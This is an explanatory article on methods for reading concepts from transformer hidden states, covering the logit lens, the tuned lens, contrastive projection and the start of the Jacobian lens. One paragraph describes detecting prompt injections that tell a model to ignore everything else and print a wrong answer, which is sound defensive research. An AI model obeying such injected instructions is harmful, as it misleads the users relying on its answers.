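# Mapping transformer hidden states to concepts with logit-lens and region-based methods

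## Hidden states, output scores and what it means to read a concept

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. It turns each piece of the input text into a vector, revises that vector through a stack of layers, and converts the last version into a prediction of the text that follows. The versions along the way are called hidden states. Training sets their values, and nobody assigns them a meaning. Yet they seem to hold information that the model works out on the way to an answer but never outputs. For example, a model completing "The capital of the country with the Louvre is" may well represent France along the way, though that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers call this an intermediate concept.

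Researchers use two families of methods to try to determine what a hidden state represents. Lens methods convert the state into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary, while region-based methods identify which part of the vector space it falls in.

### From text to scores

Decoder-only language models, the usual type, predict text from left to right. A tokenizer cuts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. To represent word order, older models add a position vector to each token's vector, while newer ones usually build position into the attention step (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

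Write $h_{\ell,t}$ for the hidden state at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{0,t}$ for the embedding. Each layer makes two additions:

$$m_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1,1},\dots,h_{\ell-1,t})$$

$$h_{\ell,t} = m_{\ell,t} + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(m_{\ell,t})$$

Each layer adds its update to the previous hidden state, so researchers call the sequence $h_{0,t}, h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{L,t}$ at position $t$ the residual stream, where $L$ is the last layer.

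Attention is the only step that takes in more than one position. It consists of several heads working in parallel. For position $t$, a head gives every position $s$ up to and including $t$ a weight $A_{t,s}$. The weights sum to 1, and each depends on how well a "query" vector computed at $t$ matches a "key" vector computed at $s$. Later positions get no weight at all. The head then passes the states through a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds them up:

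$$A_{t,t}\,W_{OV}\,h_t \;+\; \sum_{s<t} A_{t,s}\,W_{OV}\,h_s$$

The first term comes from the position itself and the second from the positions before it. The split matters because one region-based method works by deleting the second term.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. So information about an earlier word can reach a later position only through attention.

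The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply before each of these steps and again before the output. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which gives it a fixed length without changing its direction.

At the end comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one row $u_v$ for each vocabulary token $v$. The score of a token, its logit, is the inner product of its row with the normalised final state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

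$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{L,t}), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Some models also add a constant to each score, though most current ones do without it.

### One prompt from start to finish

For the prompt "The capital of France is", a transformer has five residual streams, one per token, and makes its prediction from the last, at "is". At the start, the vector in that stream holds little besides the identity of the word "is", so an attention head must bring in information about France from an earlier position.

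Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, answers 225 prompts about capitals. Two heads, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, attend mostly to the country's name and copy it to the last position. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, which removes information about the particular country, and found that these two heads contribute most to the correct answer's score. An MLP then makes the country's name stand out from the heads' other outputs, and a deep MLP adds a component pointing toward the unembedding row of the capital. The layer-9 head also does part of the conversion from country to capital on its own. The vector does not move closer to the capital at every layer, because the final layer lowers the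 correct answer's score. Lv and colleagues interpret this as a guard against overconfidence.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies the same kind of prompt in a deeper model and locates the computation elsewhere.

If early MLPs build up the state at the "France" position and attention heads at the last position then extract the capital from it, "Paris" forms at the "France" position, and a researcher who inspects only the last position will miss where this happened.

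The intermediate step also shows up in newer models. *MicroLens* (2026) follows the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" through the 34 layers of Gemma-3-4B. Under one lens, "Texas" is readable at the "Dallas" position from layer 6 and reaches the last position at layer 23, three layers before "Austin". Across the American prompts, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases. For cities elsewhere in the world, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of prompts, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital and could answer without first identifying the country.

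### Why earlier layers need an assumption

All these layer numbers depend on a way of reading hidden states that the model never reads out itself. In an ordinary run only the final state at each position meets the unembedding matrix. Its reading is part of how the model works. For an earlier state there is no such built-in reading, and the equations show what is missing. Write $\Delta_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds. Leaving normalisation aside, the scores at the end are

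$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k$$

We can compute the first term at any layer, but the later updates $\Delta_k$ also depend on $h_\ell$, because the later layers take it as input. A pattern in $h_\ell$ may score zero against every row of $W_U$ and still cause layer 20 to add an update that raises the score of "Paris". Every method for reading an earlier state therefore involves a choice about how to treat the remaining layers. The logit lens, the oldest of the lenses, omits them, while others approximate them or run them under altered conditions.

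Ma and Wolfinger (2026) point out in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* that there is no ground truth for what a hidden state means, so researchers can compare lenses only indirectly, by how well they do on another task. They argue that the network's own geometry can supply the missing ground truth. Their approach still involves a choice, because it cuts a position off from the rest of the prompt before running the remaining layers.

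### What counts as a concept

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. It need not have a name in any human language. This definition is sensible but too loose to compute with, so each method replaces it with something more precise.

For most lenses, a concept is a vocabulary token. This is useful because the model already has a vector for every token, its row of $W_U$. But tokens are based on spelling, so "Paris" with a leading space and "Paris" without one are two tokens for one city. A rare word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into fragments, and Barez and colleagues point out that a reader who sees only "photo" in a lens's output can't tell which word it belongs to.

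A second answer makes a concept a direction in the vector space. This is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version given in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), a hidden state is a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular unit vectors:

$$h = b + \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Each $v_j$ is the direction of some interpretable feature, and $\alpha_j$ measures how much of it is present. To measure a concept with direction $v$, one computes $\hat\alpha = (h-b)\cdot v$. To set it to a new strength $\alpha'$, one adds $(\alpha'-\hat\alpha)\,v$ to the state. The classic evidence for such directions comes from word vectors, where the difference between "men" and "women" roughly equals that between "king" and "queen", as *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) recounts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) adds a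 theoretical argument, showing in a simplified model of language that the next-token objective and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, together favour linear representations.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak form, in which this holds only for some concepts. They find good support for the weak form and substantial evidence against the strong one, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, which seems right.

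Whether two concept directions are perpendicular depends on the chosen inner product as well as on the model. Multiplying every unembedding row by an invertible matrix $A$ and every normalised final state by the inverse transpose of $A$ preserves the inner products between states and rows, and so the predictions, but it can change the angles between rows. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to bring states and tokens into one common space. One choice of inner product is the "causal inner product", which, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), lets researchers treat measuring a concept and steering by it within one geometry.

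A third group of researchers treats a concept as a region of the vector space, meaning a set of possible hidden states. Ma and Wolfinger define the concept "dog" as the set of final-layer vectors for which the token "dog" gets the highest score, and a category such as "pet" as a union of such sets. Other researchers fit regions to clusters of recorded hidden states. "Region" here does not mean a range of layers, such as layers 10 to 20, which is more clearly called a "band of layers".

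Finally, one can define a concept by labelled examples, for instance as whatever separates a set of positive film reviews from a set of negative ones. This works for properties with no single word or obvious direction, but the concept is only as clean as the labels. Barez and colleagues give the example of parts of speech, which correlate with word frequency, so a classifier may detect word frequency while its builders believe it detects parts of speech.

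A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one chosen property from hidden states. A lens needs no labels and ranks the entire vocabulary at once, so the researcher does not have to guess the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild hidden states from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. The directions are unnamed, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

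### Decodable, sayable, used

When a method reports "Texas" in a hidden state, three claims are easy to confuse, and none of them guarantees the others. The concept is decodable if some readout can recover it from the state. It is sayable if the model would put it into words, either as its next output or in reply to a question. It is used if later computation depends on it, so that replacing Texas with California would change the answer from Austin to Sacramento.

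Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the right answer can be read from a model's hidden states even when its output is wrong. Their prompts pair several entities with tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for one entity's task. On 400 trials with six pairs each, the final version of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, gave 272 wrong answers. A probe of the model's hidden states picked the right task on 225 of those errors. Early in training, the probe did so on only 75 of 330 errors, not far above the one in six expected from guessing among the listed tasks.

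A probe can recover the correct answer from a model's final state when the model answers wrongly, even if no information is lost between the state and the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha show this with a small example. Let the correct label $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal chance, let the final state contain $Z$ exactly, and let the two output scores be $0$ and $Z-2$. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe of the state gets every one of those errors right, but so does a decoder that uses the second score, which is −2 when $Z$ is 0 and −1 when $Z$ is 1. The model is wrong because it picks the highest score, which is the same for both labels. When the researchers trained one decoder on Pythia's final states and another on its scores for the candidate answers, they detected no advantage for the states on the fully trained model's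 errors. With only 20 training examples per class, the comparison could easily have missed a modest advantage.

Being able to decode a concept from a hidden state also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a word's parent category can be recovered linearly in four models, and whether the directions found control the models' word predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, both scores were fairly high. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often recoverable with reasonable accuracy, but the directions had only weak control. A model can also use states from which probes recover little. In image-recognition transformers trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping middle-layer states between images changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those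 states. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but swapping states had no effect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state does not affect the output.

Sayable is the least familiar of the three, and the one the Jacobian lens aims at. Anthropic, whose researchers developed the lens, describes its target as what the model "could talk about, if asked", as opposed to what it is saying now. A concept can affect the model's processing even if the model could not talk about it. Hugging Face's *J-Space* discusses an experiment on a model processing Spanish, in which an intervention disrupted the model's ability to report and reason about the language but left its automatic handling of Spanish intact. Information that the text was Spanish seems to have passed through the model by at least two routes, only one of which allowed the model to talk about it.

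Interventions come closest to showing that a model uses what a probe decodes, but even they can prove less than they appear to. When Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia's hidden states toward the answer the probe had decoded, accuracy over 400 trials rose from 32% to 75%. This shows that the later layers respond to a push in that direction, but it does not show whether the model relies on that direction without intervention.

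## The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest way to read an earlier hidden state is to treat it as if it were the last one. The logit lens takes the state after any layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The reading is the set of highest-scoring tokens. The method needs no training, and at the last layer it returns the model's prediction.

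A toy model has hidden states with two entries and a vocabulary of three tokens, with unembedding rows $(2,0)$ for "Paris", $(0,2)$ for "France" and $(1,1)$ for "the". On the prompt "The capital of the country with the Louvre is", the state at the last position is $(1,7)$ after some middle layer. Dividing by its root mean square, $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$, normalises it to $(0.2,\,1.4)$. The logits are the inner products of this normalised state with the three rows, and the table gives them with their softmax probabilities in brackets. The remaining layers add $(6,-6)$, so the final state is $(7,1)$.

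| State | Normalised | "Paris" | "France" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, $(1,7)$ | $(0.2,\,1.4)$ | 0.4 (6.5%) | 2.8 (71.8%) | 1.6 (21.6%) |
| Last layer, $(7,1)$ | $(1.4,\,0.2)$ | 2.8 (71.8%) | 0.4 (6.5%) | 1.6 (21.6%) |

Here the lens gives "France" in the middle of the network and "Paris" at the end, as we would expect if the model first identifies the country and then its capital.

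### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, applying it mainly to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so its first and last vectors both make sense when translated into tokens. Nostalgebraist tried the same translation on the vectors in between.

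Most of them made sense too, though the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave tokens that were wrong but of the right kind, and then tokens closer to the final prediction. The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "GPT-3, an", earlier layers favoured "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top token was "million" and then a comma, though the text continues with "billion". In most cases the model had narrowed its options drastically by the middle layers, even where the order of the top candidates still changed.

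To compare whole distributions, nostalgebraist used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the tuned lens also relies on:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

This measure is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and grows as $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. Its unit is the bit when the logarithms are base 2. By this measure, the reading looked more like the final output than like the input token after a single layer. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from resembling the input in early layers to resembling the output in late ones, and suggested that GPT-2 works in terms of predictions almost from the start.

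Two commenters on the post weakened this conclusion. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the size of a jump depends on which end one measures from. Measured from the input, the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and many input tokens kept ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. nostalgebraist gave the model a text that mentions what people mean when they "say plasma" and then repeats the phrase up to the word "say". The model correctly continued with "plasma", but at that last position the lens ranked the word low until the final few layers. At the word's first occurrence, "plasma" stayed readable for much longer, so looking only at the last position would wrongly suggest that the model had lost the word. A late attention head may have copied it from the first occurrence.

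### Shared coordinates and missing layers

The lens makes two assumptions. One is that all layers share coordinates, so that a concept at layer $\ell$ already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts it. The other is that the remaining layers add nothing. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write this out as an equation. In the notation used above, it is

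$$\sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta_k = 0$$

In the toy model the coordinates are shared, but the later layers add $(6,-6)$, so "France" is a correct reading of the middle state and a poor forecast of the output. Forecasting the output requires both assumptions, while reading what the state contains at layer $\ell$ requires only the shared coordinates. Someone reading the state may even hope that the later layers do a lot, since otherwise the model would have no intermediate steps to find. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, not how later layers would change it.

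A transformer's task doesn't force its layers to share coordinates. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer could first rotate its input, and the network could compute the same function while the lens returned nonsense. Worse, the lens could return a plausible but wrong answer. If the toy model stored its middle state a quarter turn clockwise, at $(7,-1)$, the lens would give "Paris" with a probability of 80%, although the state still represented France.

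Residual connections make such rotations unlikely. A layer adds an update to its input, so leaving the input unchanged is easiest. To turn $(1,7)$ into $(7,-1)$, it would have to add $(6,-8)$, a vector longer than the state itself. Training usually also includes weight decay, which penalises the squares of the model's weights. If one weight makes a total change of 10, it incurs a penalty of $10^2=100$, while ten weights that contribute 1 each incur a total penalty of only 10. This favours many small changes over one large one. However, small changes in the same direction add up over dozens of layers, so neighbouring layers should nearly agree, but distant ones may differ.

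The argument also applies only to vectors in the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, used the logit lens on the outputs of individual attention heads for 100 factual prompts that GPT-2-medium answers correctly. They counted how many of each head's top 50 tokens matched those for the whole attention step, the whole layer and the model's final state. The heads' raw outputs showed no relation to any of these. Once multiplied by the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, the outputs did match, generally more closely in deeper layers. On the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", one layer's attention step raised the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. The logit lens decoded the outputs of its two largest heads as "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities".

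### Where the logit lens fails

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) documents most of the known failures, using open models of the time with up to 20 billion parameters.

In some of those models, the logit lens gave almost nothing usable. nostalgebraist had found in 2021 that it fails on the GPT-Neo family, and tried running the last layer on each earlier state before unembedding it. This helped somewhat, but in GPT-Neo-2.7B the extended version still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

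Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens is biased towards certain tokens. They averaged its probabilities for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and took the KL divergence between the two averages, which would be zero if the lens were unbiased. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B it was 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the same measure is 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B. A bias this large makes it risky to interpret differences between layers' readings as changes in the model's prediction. If a token's probability rises from layer to layer, the reason may be that the lens underestimates that token in all contexts, but by less in later layers.

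The researchers trace part of the problem to drift between layers. For each layer of Pythia 12B, they computed the covariance matrix of its hidden states, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The further apart two layers are, the less similar their matrices are, and the last layer's matrix often differs sharply from those before it. A few coordinates also vary far more than the rest, including two that appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison, but they still found drift after removing these two.

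These findings are from 2023, and the lens has done better on several newer models. In 2026, Curth and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and LLaMA models of up to 14 billion parameters. The models had to supply the last word of short stories about families. In one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, so the correct word for her relation to Michael is "daughter". In every model, the lens began to put very high probability on family words about two thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, the right answer emerged several layers earlier for short chains of relations than for long ones. In almost all models, the probability of family words then dipped in the last few layers, much as the final layer of GPT-2 small lowers the correct answer's score. The dip was most striking in Phi-4-Reasoning. On stories with ten links, the lens gave the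 right answer up to 50% of the time at middle layers, while the model's own output was right only 10% of the time. The researchers think this is partly because they left out the chat format the model was trained to expect. The lens was therefore dependable here for a small set of possible answers in the last third of the network, but the results give little evidence about earlier layers.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report something similar from Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On a prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% of the model's depth. On two less ordinary prompts, a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, its readings were largely noise at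 every depth before the output. They still call the lens a very useful tool in practice. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, by an outside team, reports replicating the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. It lists among the paper's main claims that the logit lens and the newer Jacobian lens both work, and that the Jacobian lens works better.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues set out to repair the logit lens in two steps. If the later layers add the same vector on average whatever the input, then leaving it out produces states that the output layer never meets in normal use. So they put it back as a constant $b_\ell$. To correct for the drift, they also multiply the state by a matrix $A_\ell$, which converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer:

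$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer gets its own pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$, which they call a translator. The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts the translator to bring the lens's distribution $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final distribution:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell\right)\right]$$

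The translator is trained to match the model's prediction, whether or not the text continues that way. Belrose and colleagues chose this target so that training wouldn't reward the translator for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

Where possible, the researchers trained the translators on text held back from the model's own training data. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public set of this kind, so for those models they used held-back text from the Pile, a large open collection. The translators start as the identity, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens, and they train for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. It takes little compute because the method keeps the model's unembedding. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million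 per layer. The researchers found that such matrices take much longer to train and often predict worse.

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens. It also had lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a method predicts the actual next token, in every model compared. It worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo too. Translators usually carry over to nearby layers with little loss, and the loss grows as the layers' covariance matrices diverge (the rank correlation between loss and similarity is −0.78). This fits the idea that the translators correct for gradual drift. They also carry over to fine-tuned models. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as translators trained on Vicuna itself. The LLaMA translators did at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on ordinary text, and the difference on chat data was not significant.

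In one application, the researchers tried to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker adds an instruction to the prompt. Here the instruction was to ignore everything else and print a given wrong answer. They recorded how the probabilities of the possible answers changed from layer to layer in Pythia 12B, and trained a standard outlier detector on these changes for normal prompts. With the tuned lens, the detector was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and it did better than with the logit lens on most tasks. But a simpler method, which checks how unusual a single middle-layer state is, did worse than the tuned-lens detector on only one task.

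Another test compared the number of layers a model needs before its top answer stops changing with how late in training it settled on that answer. The two should correlate if both reflect how hard the question is. On 8 of 11 tasks, the correlation was higher when the layers were counted with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. On one task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens.

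### Do the tuned lens and the model depend on the same directions?

A trained lens can learn to rely on patterns that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with two interventions.

They first looked for the direction in hidden space whose erasure changes the tuned lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To erase a direction, they set each state's component along it to the average over the dataset. They then erased each direction in the model's own hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89. They saw no direction with a large effect on the lens and a small effect on the model.

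A direction could still affect the lens and the model differently, for example by raising the probability of "dog" in the lens and "cat" in the output. So in Pythia 160M they replaced the part of a state that lies along the ten most influential directions with the same part of a state from another text, and checked whether the lens's distribution and the model's changed in the same way. The changes agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

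This is better evidence than most lenses have, but it concerns the model's next token. In the toy model, a lens that gives "Paris" for the middle state could pass both tests, because erasing the direction for France would change both the lens's reading and the model's answer. The tests show that the lens relies on directions the model uses, but not whether the token it gives is what the state contains.

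### Does training make the lens skip steps?

The same example shows the main objection to the tuned lens, which is that training favors a lens that skips the intermediate concept. The target is the final distribution, which gives "Paris" 71.8% and "France" 6.5%. A lens that correctly returns "France" for the middle state has a KL divergence of about 2.3 bits from that target. If $A_\ell$ learns to swap the two coordinates, it turns $(1,7)$ into $(7,1)$, so the lens returns "Paris" and the divergence is zero.

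Katz and Belinkov raised an early form of this objection in 2023. They kept to the logit lens because they wanted to see the model's interim hypotheses rather than match its final output more closely. Gurnee and colleagues have since shown the effect in Claude. On the prompt about Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward. On the protein sequence it gave the next letter, and on a poem it gave whitespace. The researchers think the lens can use early signals to predict what kind of token will come next, and then gives the most likely token of that kind at every layer. The intermediate concepts don't always vanish. "Mars" appears in some layers, but ranks below the tokens the model might output.

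They also found that in the first third of the network, the translators' $A_\ell$ was close to the identity, and removing the constant $b_\ell$ made the tuned lens's readings almost the same as the logit lens's. So in these layers, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output comes from a vector that is the same for every input. This may also affect how to interpret the 2023 results, because a constant that restores common tokens to their usual frequency would lower both bias and perplexity in early layers without extracting any information from the hidden state.

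Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with their own method, the Jacobian lens, and chose the side-by-side prompts to illustrate the failures. Those prompts show that skipping happens, but not how often. In their larger comparisons, the tuned lens was also worse than the logit lens at finding intermediate concepts.

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to recover the model's developing prediction of the next token, and by that standard reaching "red" early is a success. The lens also doesn't always match the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment in which the prompt contains wrongly answered examples, which lower the model's accuracy. In BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the lens decoded better answers from earlier layers than the model finally gave. But the better answer was still a possible next token, so the experiment doesn't show that the lens can find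 a concept that isn't one.

The tuned lens can also reveal computation that the logit lens misses. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a transformer whose components each detect something specific. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave no interpretable reading of what these components wrote into the residual stream. Using a tuned lens for each layer made the computation behind a completion visible several layers earlier. The model's design is unusual, so this may not carry over to ordinary transformers.

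In other work, the choice of lens made little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports no sign of a significant change in its results after replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses, though this was an exploratory check on 100 prompts with a single training run. *LatentLens* (2026) applies both lenses to the vectors that represent parts of an image in models that pair a language model with a vision model. Averaged over layers, the tuned lens produced a share of interpretable readings 1.8 percentage points higher than the logit lens in one of the four pairings, and a lower share in the other three.

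On balance, the logit lens seems better for finding intermediate concepts that the model doesn't output, in the layers where it works. The tuned lens is better for following how a prediction develops, and for models on which the logit lens gives no usable results.

### Subtracting a second prompt

Even where its coordinates fit, the logit lens often returns tokens that would suit almost any text. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the middle-layer reading at the end of "The hot dog was" consists of words like "not", "made" and "more". At the end of "The cold dog was" it is the same. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, removes what such prompts have in common. The method runs both prompts, subtracts one hidden state from the other at the same layer and position, and multiplies the difference by the unembedding matrix:

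$$W_U\,(h^{\mathrm{hot}}_\ell - h^{\mathrm{cold}}_\ell)$$

Whatever the two states share cancels out. The highest-scoring tokens relate to the first prompt and the lowest-scoring to the second. For the hot dog, Tuomi found "fried", "crispy" and "delicious" from layer 8 on. The other end of the list had "grooming" and "Paw". The method needs no training and leaves out the final normalisation, which hardly affected the top five tokens in Tuomi's checks. Du and colleagues had already used the same operation to study how reasoning models reflect on their answers, and Tuomi develops it into a general method.

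The results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The hidden state of a prompt's first token has a norm about twenty times that of the others, so any difference there outweighs differences at later tokens. Changing "The" to "the" in only one of the two prompts moved the highest-ranked food word at layer 20 from rank 3 to rank 12. Tuomi therefore starts both prompts with the same few words. The token at the reading position should also match, because a swap as minor as "boring" for "dull" can hide the difference of interest until the last layers.

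The result also depends on whether the model predicts the same next token for both prompts. At "Japan" in "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan", it predicts "is" for both, and the difference decodes to words about places on one side and money on the other. One token later, the predictions differ, and the lists contain "Tokyo" and "yen". A pair with the same next-token prediction can therefore reveal information that a position holds for later use, which that prediction would otherwise hide.

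Tuomi checked the hot dog example with interventions. Replacing the hot-dog state with the cold-dog state at the word "dog" removed the food meaning at layer 2 but had little effect at layer 20. At "was", the pattern was reversed. The information seems to form at "dog" and then move to "was". Tuomi also separated the difference between the two states into three directions, for being edible, being a pet, and being hot. At layer 20, moving the cold-dog state along the edible direction alone raised food's share of the combined probability of food and animal words from 0 to only 3%, and moving it along the pet direction alone raised it to 1%. Changing both raised it to 98%. Changing temperature had no effect, although the two states clearly differ in it. So the states of two prompts can differ in a concept that doesn't affect the answer. A list full of food words also doesn't show that the food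 answer depends on two changes together, making the state more edible and less like a pet.

But a missing token doesn't show that a concept is missing. At the word "dog", the comparison ranked "fried" first in Phi-2, while the best food word ranked 17th in Pythia-1.4B and 60th in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Averaging over five comparisons, with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs, improved the last two ranks to 3rd and 20th. Yet a probe trained on clear examples of food and animals classified the "dog" in "hot dog" as food with at least 99% probability in all three models.

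Tuomi explains the gap with a threshold. A hidden state with $d$ entries has some chance alignment with each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. To stand out from the best of these chance matches, a token's direction must account for more than a share

$$f^* = \frac{2\ln(2V)}{d + 2\ln(2V)}$$

of the vector's squared length. For Phi-2 this is 0.89%. At the end of the prompt "delicious" reaches 1.9% by layer 24. "Fried" accounts for only 0.6% at the word "dog", even though it tops the list there. The lens ranks tokens by inner product, so a token with a long row in the unembedding matrix can come first without being closely aligned with the state.

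### The same distinction in five networks

If the tokens in a reading are the model's concepts, networks trained in the same way should give similar tokens. Tuomi tested this on five versions of Pythia-410M that have the same architecture, tokenizer and training data and differ only in their random initial weights. Each network processed four pairs of prompts, which contrast a wonderful film with a terrible one, hot metal with cold, tomorrow with yesterday, and growing up in Paris speaking French with growing up in Tokyo speaking Japanese.

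The ten highest-ranked tokens hardly overlapped between networks. Tuomi measured overlap as the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.08, or one or two shared tokens out of ten. For the film reviews, one network's list began with "capture" and "captures" and another's with "tail" and "tails". Nationality was easier to recognise. All five lists began with "Alger", probably the start of "Algeria" or "Algerian", followed by "France" in three networks, "Québec" in one and "Belgium" in another.

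The distinctions themselves were much more consistent across networks. For each pair of prompts, Tuomi also compared the scores of words for the intended concept with those of words for its opposite. The intended words scored higher in all 20 combinations of network and prompt pair, by between 2.8 and 5.9. So all five networks distinguish a good film from a bad one along a direction that favours words of praise over words of criticism, but the tokens that score highest along that direction differ between networks.

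This counts against treating the top token as the name of a concept, as most lenses in effect do. Tuomi advises choosing words for the concept and its opposite and comparing their scores, or adding the direction to a hidden state and observing what the model does. However, this requires guessing the concept first, and lenses were attractive because they made that unnecessary. The size of the effect in larger models is uncertain. Pythia-410M is small, and many of its top tokens were fragments of words, which may vary between networks more than clear words do. Tuomi also tested only differences between states. At the last layer, single-state readings from the five networks should agree far more, since all five learned to predict the same text.

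The logit lens, the tuned lens and contrastive projection all end with the unembedding matrix, so choosing better prompts or words does not reveal information that the model never writes along the direction of any token.

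## The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to find verbalizable concepts. Like the earlier lenses, it ends with the unembedding matrix. The logit lens skips the remaining layers, whereas the J-lens replaces them with an estimate of how they respond, on average, to a small change in the hidden state.

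### From derivatives to a lens

For a function with one input and one output, the derivative is the change in the output per unit of a very small change in the input. The Jacobian extends this to functions between vectors. If $f$ turns a hidden state with $d$ entries into another with $d$ entries, its Jacobian $J$ is a $d \times d$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial f_i/\partial h_j$, the rate at which output entry $i$ changes with input entry $j$. For a small change $\delta$,

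$$f(h+\delta) \approx f(h) + J\delta$$

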